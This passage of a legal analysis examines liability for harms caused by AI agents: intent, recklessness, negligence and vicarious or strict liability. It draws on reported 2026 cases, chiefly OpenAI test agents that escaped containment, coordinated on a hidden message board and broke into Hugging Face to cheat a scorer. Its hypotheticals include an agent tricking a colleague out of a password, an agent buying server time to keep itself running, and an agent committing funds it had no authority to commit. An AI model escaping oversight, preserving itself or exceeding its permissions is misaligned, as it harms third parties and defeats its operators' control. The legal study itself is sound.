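The government must also prove that the person accessed the computer intentionally and without authorization, which is the first element in the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer* (2019). On the known facts, the claim fails here because OpenAI's instructions limited its agents to a weakness in a test program, whereas Perplexity's users sent their assistant to Amazon. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, argues that who accesses a computer should depend on whether the agent is still doing its user's task. The claim fails under that test too, because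 OpenAI's agents were no longer doing their assigned task when they broke into Hugging Face.

The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't fill this gap, because both defendants meant to get in and misjudged the effects, whereas OpenAI's agents got in despite being told not to. Morris's worm did spread without further direction from him, as Cohen and colleagues point out, but he had designed it to get into computers where he had no account, so every break-in was the kind of thing he had planned. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the carmaker deliberately sent a software update to a customer's car and accidentally damaged the car.

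OpenAI disabled the filters and resumed the tests after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which is evidence that it took a risk. But under clause (B), recklessness is enough only for the damage, and recklessness about damage does not prove that anybody intended the access.

A prosecutor might try to prove intention by combining what different employees knew. Mukherjee and Chang describe the doctrine of collective knowledge, under which a US appeals court held in 1987 that a bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. From what they had seen in May and June, OpenAI's teams together knew a lot about misbehaving agents, but not enough to be practically certain that the agents would break into another company. If staff had found the agents inside Hugging Face's systems and left them running, a jury could reasonably find that OpenAI intended the access from then on.

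Proving damage is also a problem for the prosecution, because the Act defines it as impairing the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. The agents downloaded four private repositories, and copying something doesn't obviously impair it. Clause (a)(2) covers obtaining information and doesn't require damage, but it also requires intentional access. PocketOS's agent plainly did damage when it deleted the production database, but it used a valid token from PocketOS's own account, so it is doubtful that the access was unauthorized.

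Anthropic believed that the machine it told its models to break into was part of a closed exercise, although the instruction makes its incidents look worse for the company at first. The law professor Orin Kerr notes that most laws against unauthorized access require a person to know both that they are gaining access and that they lack authorization. Anthropic meant to break into a practice target, which it was entitled to do, and its mistake about the internet connection seems to be just what Congress meant to exclude, according to the Senate report.

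Ryan Calo, a law professor, also doubts that a criminal case over the OpenAI attack would succeed. In the Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he said that the company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explained as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That is closer to the Code's definition of knowledge than of recklessness, and knowledge would be harder to prove.

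Cohen and colleagues also point to an executive order of June 2026 that directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That may lead to more prosecutions, but a president can't remove an element from an offence. Civil claims under the Act also require intentional access, because a victim can sue only over a violation, and the Act bars suits for the negligent design of software. Hugging Face would do better to sue for ordinary negligence under state law.

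### Whether a system's own aims can be intentions

Intent would be easy to establish if an agent's aims counted, because OpenAI's agents plainly set out to get into Hugging Face. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that whether an agent understood it was acting on real systems may be among the most important facts in such a case, but that this does not by itself settle whether any legal standard of intent is met. Four recent accounts differ on how much weight to give an agent's aims.

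Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a definition that could apply to a machine. It needs only a set of possible actions, beliefs about what each would cause, and a utility function that scores the outcomes. Roughly, an agent that does $a$ intends to affect $X$ if, once $X$ is guaranteed to turn out as it would under $a$, some other action $a'$ would be at least as good:

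$U(a) \le U(a', X \leftarrow X_a)$.

The arrow means that $X$ is held at the value $a$ would have given it. The full definition averages over what the agent is unsure of and uses the smallest set of outcomes that passes. The idea is that if you would no longer act once an outcome was guaranteed, you were acting to bring about that outcome.

A hypothetical invoice agent has learned to pay every overdue bill. It gets one point for each bill it pays and none for wages, and its only other option is to do nothing.

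| Outcome held fixed | Points for paying all 24 bills | Points for doing nothing | Does the agent intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 24 suppliers have their money | 24 | 24 | Yes |
| The payroll fails | 24 | 0 | No |

Like double effect, the definition treats the unpaid wages as a side effect. It also counts means as intended. In Borrowed password, if the agent were guaranteed the director's password anyway, it could skip the trick and still pay the invoice, so it intends to get the password. The result is different for the finance manager when the test uses the manager's own beliefs and wishes. The manager gained nothing from the stolen password except through a plan they never thought of, so they did not intend the agent to get it. The agent can therefore intend something that no person behind it intends, and the definition gives no reason to attribute that intention to any of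 them.

The utility function is hard to find in practice. Nobody can read one directly from a neural network, and different parts of a system may suggest different ones, as the CoinRun agent's behaviour and its critic did.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take the opposite view in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They compare AI programs to agents that have no intentions but create risks for people. As Gervais and Nay summarise the argument, the law can either ascribe an intention to such entities or hold somebody to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. Ayres and Balkin favour the second approach for AI. A court would then ask whether the people who designed and used the agent took reasonable care, and would not have to decide what the agent intended. This works well for compensation but doesn't help with offences like clause (B), where Congress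 made intention an element and carelessness isn't enough.

Gervais and Nay prefer the first strategy, within limits. They argue that legal intent has always been more a tool for allocating responsibility than a description of someone's state of mind, since courts already attribute intent to companies. They would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, depending on five factors: its autonomy, its persistence, how much its design encourages reliance, how opaque it is, and where it is deployed. A system might meet the threshold in tort but not in criminal law, and people would always bear the ultimate responsibility.

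The first experiment, meant to show that persistence is real, gave an agent a programming task sabotaged with missing software, permission errors and corrupted files. In 50 trials the agent often changed its method but never switched to a different goal. In a second experiment, two agents negotiated 100 times and invented budget limits that their instructions did not contain. The results are suggestive, though a single programming task is a narrow test and an AI coding agent largely built, ran and evaluated the experiments. The factors are also an odd mixture, because persistence is evidence of what a system was aiming at, while opacity and a risky setting are not, though they may be good reasons to make somebody pay.

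Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, the most practical of the four, is that courts treat a system's observable goal-directedness as a proxy for human intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. They compare a system's objective to a company policy, calling the objective "the encoded, operational will of its human creators". If a developer rewards a model for getting around copyright protections, the reward function is strong evidence of what the developer wanted. A broad objective, such as maximising engagement whatever the consequences, would instead suggest recklessness or negligence.

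The proxy works when the system pursues the goal that somebody wrote, but fails when training has produced a different goal, as in CoinRun. A court that inferred what the designers wanted from the agent's behaviour would conclude that they didn't care about the coin. In Server bills, where the agent buys server time to keep itself running, the court would conclude that somebody wanted the agent to survive. Mukherjee and Chang partly accept this. They say that new emergent behaviours may be hard to attribute to particular design choices, and they would find no fault where a reasonable developer could not have predicted the behaviour and weak safeguards had not enabled it.

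Courts could avoid the mistake by looking at the reward and the instructions separately from the behaviour. The first two are evidence of what people wanted, while the behaviour is evidence of what the system had learned to pursue. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' messages show a determined effort to get in, but OpenAI's instructions prohibited it. The training records are less favourable to OpenAI because they show that it rewarded agents that had broken out of their limits. It gave those rewards by mistake, so they don't show that it wanted break-ins, but they are evidence of what it could have foreseen.

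## Recklessness, negligence and what could be foreseen

People who intended no harm can still be at fault for risking it. The *Model Penal Code* treats them as reckless if they noticed a serious risk and took it anyway, and as negligent if they should have noticed it but didn't. Their fault depends on what they foresaw or could have foreseen, so a developer or deployer raises a serious defence by saying that nobody expected an agent's behaviour.

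### What makes risk-taking reckless

Under the Code, a person is reckless about a result if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of causing it, and if this is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Suppose again that leaving employees unpaid were a crime. The finance manager has told the agent to clear all overdue accounts in a week when the firm can't afford both those and the payroll. To show that the manager was reckless, a prosecutor would have to prove four things:

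- The manager was aware of the risk. An email saying "let's hope it leaves enough for Friday" would be strong evidence. If the thought never crossed the manager's mind, there was no recklessness, however obvious the danger was.
- The risk was substantial. The Code gives no minimum probability, and a small chance of a terrible result can be enough.
- Nothing justified the risk. The Code's commentary gives the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will probably kill the patient, because the patient has no safer chance. The manager only wanted to pay some suppliers a few days sooner.
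- Ignoring the risk was a gross deviation from acceptable conduct. A manager who told the agent to leave enough for the wages, and trusted it to comply, might escape on this ground. One who brushed aside two warnings from the payroll clerk probably wouldn't.

Awareness of risk is harder to judge with AI agents because people often know that they can't predict what an agent will do. A manager who thinks "I have no idea what this thing will do with our money" is arguably aware of a risk to the payroll, since most of the money is there to pay wages. Vague unease about AI would not be enough, because the person must be aware of a risk of the particular result that the offence covers.

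Under the Code, a person who is unaware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk is negligent if they should have been aware of it and failing to notice it was a gross deviation from reasonable care. Criminal negligence therefore requires more than an ordinary lapse. Where the definition of an offence mentions no state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness. In a civil claim for compensation, an ordinary lapse is enough, so the manager who never thought about the payroll could be liable for that failure.

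### The Hand formula and the invoice agent

US judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944, a tug's crew working on mooring lines in New York Harbor accidentally set a barge adrift. It hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's own attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak in time to save it. Judge Learned Hand held that the owner should have kept somebody aboard during working hours. On his test, a person is careless for leaving out a precaution if

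$B < P \times L$,

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it, and $L$ is the loss if the harm happens.

The firm could have narrowed the agent's permissions so that the payment software refused any payment that would leave less than Friday's payroll in the bank. Suppose keeping this limit up to date would cost $1,200 a year in staff time. If the payroll fails, the loss is what the delay costs the employees in overdraft charges and late rent, say $500 each, or $30,000 for all sixty. The loss doesn't include the full $105,000 payroll because the firm still owes the wages.

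| Chance per year that the agent spends the payroll | Expected loss | Is it careless to omit the $1,200 limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $300 | No |
| 4% | $1,200 | No, but only just |
| 10% | $3,000 | Yes |

The limit would also have interrupted Server bills, in which the agent buys server time to keep itself running, because the software would have stopped the eleventh payment whatever it was for. A firm might never imagine an agent paying to keep itself running, but omitting the limit would still be careless if the ordinary danger of overpaying suppliers justified one.

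The limit wouldn't help in Borrowed password, where the agent steals the finance director's password and gets past the software. The firm could also have required a code from the director's phone. If that cost $300 a year and the chance of such a trick was 0.5%, the expected loss would be $150, and the firm would not be careless to leave out the code. The employees lose the same amount in both cases, but the firm is at fault only where the danger was likely enough to be worth preventing.

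These probabilities are invented, and real firms rarely know them. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, says that the Hand test struggles with AI agents, which are unpredictable and opaque. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 90% chance that its agent is a careful one, which would spend the payroll with a probability of 1% a year, and a 10% chance that it is a careless one, for which the probability is 50%. The overall probability is

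$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.059$,

and the expected loss is $1,770. The firm should therefore pay for the limit, even though the agent is probably one that doesn't need it. Not knowing the probability doesn't excuse the firm, because the formula uses the average over everything the firm thinks possible, and a small chance of a very careless agent can dominate that average.

Uncertainty also gives the firm a reason to test the agent. If a trial run with a low bank balance reliably showed which kind of agent the firm had, the firm would need the limit only one time in ten. Its expected cost would fall from $1,200 to $390 (a tenth of $1,200, plus nine tenths of the $300 expected loss from a careful agent). A trial would therefore be worth running if it cost less than $810, and skipping a cheap one could in itself be negligent.

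The formula becomes less useful as the possible loss grows. If the loss were $30 million, a $1,200 precaution would be worth buying at any probability above 0.004%, and nobody can tell whether the probability for a new kind of agent is that high. The verdict would depend almost entirely on whose guess the court believed. Jurors are also tempted to guess too high because they know the harm happened, although they have to judge the risk as it would have looked to a reasonable person beforehand.

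### How exactly somebody must foresee the harm

Foreseeability can matter at three stages of a US negligence case, as Abungu explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026). A judge decides whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, and in most states considers foreseeability in doing so. A jury then usually decides whether the defendant breached that duty, and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the injury for the defendant to be liable (proximate cause).

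How foreseeable a harm seems depends on how specifically it is described. The claimant will say only that an agent did something unauthorized, because anybody could have foreseen that, while the defendant will list the exact steps the agent took, a sequence nobody could have predicted. Several accurate descriptions of the attack on Hugging Face differ greatly in how foreseeable they make it seem.

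| Description | Had something like it happened before 8 July 2026? |
|---|---|
| Agents broke the rules of their task | Yes, often |
| Agents reached the internet when they should have had no access | Yes, on 26 May |
| Agents used other people's Hugging Face credentials | Yes, on 13 and 26 May |
| Hundreds of agents jointly attacked another company | No known case |
| Agents broke in through two unknown flaws in how Hugging Face processed data files | No |

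The third row comes from OpenAI's technical report. On 13 May, an agent used a Hugging Face token that somebody had accidentally made public to look for a missing file. On 26 May, agents found six more and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July break-in. It is unclear whether the employees who noticed forbidden internet access in May knew about the tokens.

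The fourth row seems to have surprised even specialists. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes finding 1,200 agents in contact with one another and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. Cotra's surprise is good evidence that the scale was hard to foresee, though OpenAI, unlike Cotra, had months of its own records to learn from.

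Courts have no fixed rule for choosing between such descriptions. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and exploded, severely burning an eight-year-old boy. The House of Lords found the Post Office liable because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion was not foreseeable. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a lid fell into a vat of molten liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but instead a chemical reaction nobody knew about made the liquid erupt a minute or so later, burning a man standing nearby. The English Court of Appeal found his employer not liable. Both victims were burned by an obvious source of heat, so the different outcomes are hard to explain.

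US courts can also interpret foreseeability broadly. In a 1938 New York case that Abungu cites, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* offers a more principled way to choose. A defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. A man who hands a loaded gun to a child isn't liable if the child drops it and breaks somebody's toe, because the risk that made handing over the gun careless was that it might go off.

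This works well for AI agents. The broadcaster KQED said of the July incident that OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company. Developers isolate such tests because agents that are good at hacking might attack real systems. If OpenAI was careless about isolating them, it was careless because they might attack a real company, so the route they took to do so doesn't matter. But if a hacking agent had annoyed a stranger by posting poetry on a public forum, the risk of an attack wouldn't make OpenAI liable for that.

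### Whether unpredictability is the developer's own doing

When developers plead surprise at what their systems did, Abungu replies that they made those systems unpredictable. The argument starts from abstraction, computer scientists' term for describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and how the two are related. An engineer designing a coffee machine, for example, specifies water, beans and coffee but not where the beans come from. Abungu takes this example from Andrew Selbst and colleagues, who argue that an engineer who leaves something out is also making a claim about who is responsible for it.

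On this view, a developer makes a similar choice when it trains a large neural network by reinforcement learning. It specifies a reward and lets the system find its own way to earn it, giving up the ability to predict what the system will do in every situation in return for a more capable product. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let a developer escape liability because of unpredictability that it accepted for the sake of performance.

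Abungu considers the objection that complex systems are inherently opaque, and replies that developers could have built something more transparent, such as a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions). This is the weakest part of the argument, because no decision tree can do what a modern agent does, and the alternative to an unpredictable agent is often no agent. But Abungu's argument doesn't require a more transparent alternative. Developers choose to build an agent, release it and give it tools, and they also choose much of the training that determines how it behaves. Comparable models differ widely in how often they cheat, which suggests that developers have considerable control over that behaviour.

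Abungu would change only how judges decide whether a duty exists, leaving breach and proximate cause alone. Courts in some states, such as Oregon, effectively assume a duty. Courts in others, such as Iowa, assume one unless there are strong policy reasons against it, and Abungu would accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security. In states like New York, where the duty depends on the details of each case, judges would instead treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent as one broad category of foreseeable harm.

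Abungu gives the example of a hospital whose agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. In New York, the developer could ask a judge to end the case early, arguing that nobody could have predicted this particular scheduling error. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would reject that argument, and a jury would decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The rule would not help the firm's employees, who lost money but were not physically injured, or Hugging Face. It also applies only to developers, which fits the argument because the wholesale firm chose to use an agent but did not choose how it was trained.

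Two other legal scholars reach similar conclusions in different ways. According to Abungu, Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable when they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Weil would apply this rule at the later stage of proximate cause, so it helps claimants only if a judge has already let the case go ahead. Abungu's rule is meant for states where judges often dismiss such cases before that stage.

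Herbosch thinks existing negligence and product law can handle AI harm with a few adjustments, and gives more attention to users. Developers are usually in the best position to prevent harm, but a doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should bear some responsibility. Herbosch also suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice for cases where nobody can tell whether more care would have prevented the harm. If better training would have given the sixty employees a 40% chance of being paid on time, the developer would owe them 40% of their $30,000 loss, or $12,000.

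The main objection to Abungu's category is that it excludes almost nothing. Nearly every injury an agent could cause comes from misuse, misalignment or malfunction, so developers would owe practically everyone a duty covering almost any injury. Two of the scholars Abungu discusses, Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, add that holding people responsible for harms they can't foresee won't make them more careful, since they can't take precautions against something they haven't thought of.

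Abungu replies that owing a duty does not by itself make a developer liable, because the jury can still find that the developer took reasonable care or that the injury was too remote. That is a fair answer to the fear of unlimited liability, provided juries apply those limits seriously. Many precautions also work without anyone foreseeing the particular harm. A firm that sets a payroll limit, or a laboratory that disconnects a test from the internet, is protected against schemes that nobody there has imagined.

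Herbosch raises a different worry, that making liability easy to establish could delay useful products. Later users and the wider public may gain from an early, imperfect agent, but its developer can't charge them for that benefit and could still have to pay for all the harm. This is a reason to limit damages or share the cost with the public, but a poor reason to treat a foreseeable harm as unforeseeable.

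### How long surprise remains an excuse

An agent's misbehaviour is still emergent after it has been published, because "emergent" describes where the behaviour came from. If an agent learns to cheat during training, nobody designed the cheating, even if everyone expected it. But publication can make the next case foreseeable. Suppose a reliable published test shows that the firm's model is one of the careless ones. The chance that the agent will spend the payroll then rises from 5.9% to 50%, and the expected loss from $1,770 to $15,000.

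How long someone can claim that a behaviour was unforeseeable depends on who they are. A developer's internal records can show that it knew of the behaviour long before the public did. Once the behaviour is public, other developers should know about it too, and a court could expect the same of a business whose main work is deploying agents. The finance manager of a small firm could reasonably take longer to find out. For recklessness, publication is only indirect evidence, because a prosecutor has to show that the defendant knew of the risk, and the defendant may not have read what was published.

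What the two companies could have foreseen depends partly on when their incidents happened. Anthropic's earliest test run to reach real systems took place in April 2026, before either company had disclosed such an incident. By 1 September, Axios was reporting in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. Today, a laboratory that made Anthropic's mistake about an internet connection would have a much weaker excuse.

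How much a warning counts also depends on how specific it is. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) points out that researchers had been warning about such incidents for years. But an engineer can't work out which connection to cut from a general warning about AI, only from something more specific, such as an alert that agents in a particular test are probing a particular network. Evidence about one model also may not apply to its successor, so a new model can surprise its developer even when the general problem is well known.

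Companies may stop looking for misbehaviour, or stop publishing what they find, if every report makes the next harm easier to blame on them. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence addresses a similar problem by barring claimants from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. Many courts don't extend this protection to investigation reports. But not looking or not publishing gives a company only limited protection, because negligence covers what it should have known, and claimants can usually obtain its internal records once they sue.

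### Was the July 2026 testing reckless?

Security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that OpenAI was being "completely reckless" with its models, citing the reduced safeguards (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). At the end of September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

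The nonprofit suing OpenAI has to prove more than recklessness, because its complaint relies on a state law against knowingly accessing a computer without permission, or causing somebody else to (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The complaint also cites the California statute that bars defendants from pleading that an AI system caused harm autonomously. That statute would stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it wouldn't establish that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

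The case for recklessness is based mainly on what OpenAI's staff saw before 8 July. Some had noticed forbidden internet access in May. After the alert of 27 June, others let the run continue even though responders had found agents using the package store to reach other parts of the network. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), a Lawfare podcast, that an escaping agent would fail to alarm people only if they were used to agents constantly trying such things.

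If Salib is right, staff knew agents often tried to get out. But the same experience could have led them to think the attempts were harmless, since none had yet done serious damage. Salib also mentions speculation that the employee who noticed the activity in May saw only one agent posting and didn't realise others were too. The independent investigation can't settle this, because it concentrated on 7 to 13 July and Redwood Research says the earlier training incidents were outside its scope.

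*OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, in Above the Law, argues the opposite. Developers normally remove safeguards to find out how dangerous a model is, much as carmakers crash-test cars. OpenAI tried to contain the agents and never told them to attack Hugging Face, so the article finds none of the "hallmarks of criminal recklessness". OpenAI says it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. Anthropic had also removed the safeguards from its own hacking tests.

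Salib finds the comparison with crash tests only partly helpful, because cars, unlike AI systems, can't set up a secret message board to work out how to cheat. Following common practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court found two tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radios to warn them of a storm, even though most tugs had none. But common practice matters for recklessness, since it is hard to call conduct a gross deviation if most careful people in the field do the same.

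Both sides tend to treat the testing as a single decision, but OpenAI made several, and some are much easier to defend than others.

Removing the filters was justified because a developer needs to know what a model can do to choose the right safeguards for its release. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), experts say the models seem to have passed a risk level in OpenAI's own policies. That would count seriously against the company if it had known beforehand, but the experts inferred this from the attack.

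Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning, and the need to measure their hacking ability doesn't explain why. A program that reads what an agent writes doesn't stop the agent from hacking, so OpenAI could have used one without spoiling the test. The company already ran such programs on most of its internal coding agents. The current version would have caught the problem in time, but OpenAI improved it with hindsight, so the July version might have done worse.

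The Hand formula gives a rough idea of whether monitoring was worth its cost. The outside investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse the records, according to Frazier and colleagues. If monitoring the test had cost as much, and a break-in at another company would cause $10 million of harm (an invented figure), leaving the monitor off would be negligent at any probability of a break-in above 4%. Agents had already got online in May and probed the network in June, so 4% doesn't look like a high estimate, and the case for negligence is strong.

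Letting the run continue on 27 June comes closest to recklessness, because the responders knew that the agents were misusing the package store and could have stopped them. But a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody realised the agents might attack an outside company, and that the decision fell far short of what a careful engineer would have done. That person's position matters because, for many offences under the *Model Penal Code*, a company is guilty only if its board or a senior manager took part in the crime or recklessly tolerated it. OpenAI says its leaders didn't understand what the messages meant. Federal courts, however, can convict a company based on a more junior employee's state of mind.

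It is also uncertain whether stopping the run would have prevented the attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found a new way to exchange messages on 8 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the package store. But according to the technical report, the internal model behind most of the attack had been in training while the earlier message board and internet access were available. If it learned to look for other agents during that training, the most important mistake was leaving that access open in May and June.

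The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to call reckless. OpenAI had withdrawn the shared credential, blocked the known weak points and restricted what agents could ask the package store to do. A company that takes these steps has not ignored the risk, even if the steps prove inadequate. But OpenAI had just found that its agents could take over the package store through an unknown flaw, and it let them use the same software again without monitoring their reasoning. The agents found another unknown flaw within two days. A reasonable engineer would have expected the software to have another one, even though nobody could have said which flaw it would be.

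## Liability that does not depend on fault: employees, animals and products

A company that took every reasonable precaution isn't negligent, so under negligence law it owes nothing for harm that its agent does anyway. Other rules could still make it pay. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm regardless of intention or carelessness. Vicarious liability is liability for what someone else did, as when an employer is liable for harm caused by an employee. Neither requires the person who pays to be at fault. Whether that person gave the agent its power on purpose can still matter, because each rule covers only some harms, and which ones it covers often depends on whether the behaviour was expected or whose purpose it served.

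### Employees who break the rules

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* sets out the usual US rule in section 7.07. An employer is liable for a tort (a civil wrong, such as careless driving) that an employee commits within the scope of employment. That scope includes assigned work and anything else the employee does subject to the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

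In *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc* (2012), the Arizona Supreme Court adopted this test. A man working on a gas compressor in Mexico was staying at a hotel in Arizona at his employer's expense. One evening, while driving back from a restaurant with a colleague, he hit a motorcyclist. The employer was not liable, because the worker was on his own time and the company did not control where, when or whether he ate dinner.

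An employer can't escape liability by forbidding the act. In an English case of 1862, a London bus company had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across the road to block a rival bus and overturned it. The company was liable if he had done this to win business for the company and not out of private spite.

An agent that pursues its assigned goal by forbidden means is much like the bus driver. Suppose the sales director had asked a human assistant, instead of an agent, for the rival's price list, and the assistant had guessed a password to get it. The rival could probably sue the firm, even if the staff handbook banned guessing passwords. The invoice cases also have different outcomes depending on whose purpose a human clerk would have been serving.

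| Case | What a human clerk would have done | Within the scope of the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue bills | Paid the firm's bills, each below the ceiling | Yes |
| Borrowed password | Tricked a colleague out of a password to pay the firm's bill | Probably |
| Server bills | Bought herself a boat, in instalments below the ceiling | Probably not |
| Server transfer | Tricked a colleague out of a password and bought the boat outright | No |

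Whether an act falls within the scope of employment therefore depends mainly on the employee's purpose, not on whether the employer granted the means. An important exception protects victims who relied on authority that the employer gave the employee. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a solicitors' clerk tricked a client into signing her property over to him. He was acting entirely for himself, but the House of Lords held the firm liable because it had put him in charge of that kind of business.

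Expectations also mattered more under the older *Restatement (Second) of Agency*. An employee's intentional use of force was within the scope of employment only if it was "not unexpectable" by the employer, according to Employer-Employee Law's *Section 23 Restatement (Second) of Agency* (2008). A nightclub would be more likely to be liable for a bouncer who hit a customer than for a cloakroom attendant who did.

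The hard part with AI is finding out whose purpose the agent was serving. An agent might buy server time so that it can go on paying the firm's bills, or because it has learned to stay switched on whatever happens to the bills. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests that courts should look for the answer in the agent's logs, using four questions:

- Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
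- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as a large financial commitment, without asking?

If the chain exists, the agent used an unauthorised means to its assigned goal. If it does not, or if the agent adopted a new final goal, Yao calls the behaviour a "frolic", the traditional term for an employee leaving their work to pursue their own purposes.

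Yao takes one example from a March 2026 New York Times story. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Yao treats the agreement as an unauthorised means to Heyneman's goal, because sponsorship was the agent's way of getting him into Davos.

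Under the bus company's rule, Heyneman would be liable for what the agent did. Yao instead compares him to a customer who hires an independent contractor, because he chose the goal but not the method, and customers generally aren't liable for how contractors work. If the agent is on a frolic, Yao again would not hold the user liable, but would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. Users would therefore usually avoid liability in both situations, unless they knowingly gave the agent too much freedom.

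The contractor comparison suits a consumer like Heyneman, who can't change how the product works, better than it suits the wholesale firm. Section 7.07 defines an employer as someone who controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done. The firm writes the agent's instructions, sets its permissions and can stop it mid-task, which is more control than most employers have over their staff. Another difference from a contractor is that nobody harmed by an AI agent can sue it.

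That last point is a problem for vicarious liability in general, because the rule requires an employee who has committed a tort, and software can't commit one. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, would solve this by treating autonomous machines as legal agents but not legal persons, with whoever deployed a machine liable for tortious harm it caused in the course of its deployment. Until courts accept something like this, claimants can argue that the deployer chose the agent carelessly or failed to supervise it. Gabison and Xian (2025) describe both claims in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, but both require fault.

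Even if courts accepted the rule, it would help victims least when an agent's behaviour was strangest. The agents in OpenAI's own test attacked Hugging Face to deceive the test's scorer. A human employee who burgled another company to cheat in an exam set by her employer would hardly be serving the employer's purposes. OpenAI would therefore have a better defence against vicarious liability than a firm whose agent broke into another company's systems to do its assigned job.

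### The guard dog and the family pet

Animals act for their own purposes, so the law on animals doesn't depend on whether a dog was serving its owner. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm it causes, even if it was carefully caged. The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that it had a dangerous tendency abnormal for its kind, and the harm came from that tendency. Otherwise the victim has to prove carelessness.

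Suppose a scrapyard owner trains a dog to attack intruders. It gets out through a fence that anyone would have thought sound, and bites a postman. The owner taught the dog to attack, so can't deny knowing about the danger, and has to pay. Now suppose a family's Labrador, which has never shown any aggression, bites a visiting child. The family isn't strictly liable. If the dog bites a second child, the family is in the same position as the scrapyard owner, though they never wanted a dog that bites. (People call this the "one-bite rule", although lunging at people may be warning enough.)

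Under this approach, liability is stricter for a power given on purpose than for unexpected behaviour, but only until the keeper learns about the behaviour. A company that runs an agent trained to hack would be like the scrapyard owner. The wholesale firm would be like the family until its agent first tricked a bookkeeper, or until the firm had reason to know that it might.

The requirement that the tendency be abnormal fits AI poorly. A farmer who keeps an ordinary bull is not strictly liable merely because bulls are dangerous, since that danger is normal for bulls. AI models currently differ so much in how often they cheat that the worst ones look abnormal. But if every model cheated in 60% of runs, no model's cheating would be abnormal, and the rule would protect victims less even though the danger had grown.

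Statutes in California and many other US states make a dog's owner liable for its first bite, even if the owner did not know the dog was dangerous.

Huberman thinks autonomous machines are unlike wild animals, because a machine may be safer than the person it replaces. This argument is persuasive for the example given, a self-driving car, but much less so for a model that a company is testing with its hacking filters off. A bigger weakness of the animal analogy is that the keeper pays and the breeder doesn't. That made sense for dogs, but a developer has far more influence over how an agent behaves than a breeder has over a puppy. OpenAI was both breeder and keeper in July 2026, so it would have to pay under this rule, but the maker of the wholesale firm's agent would not.

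### Abnormally dangerous activities

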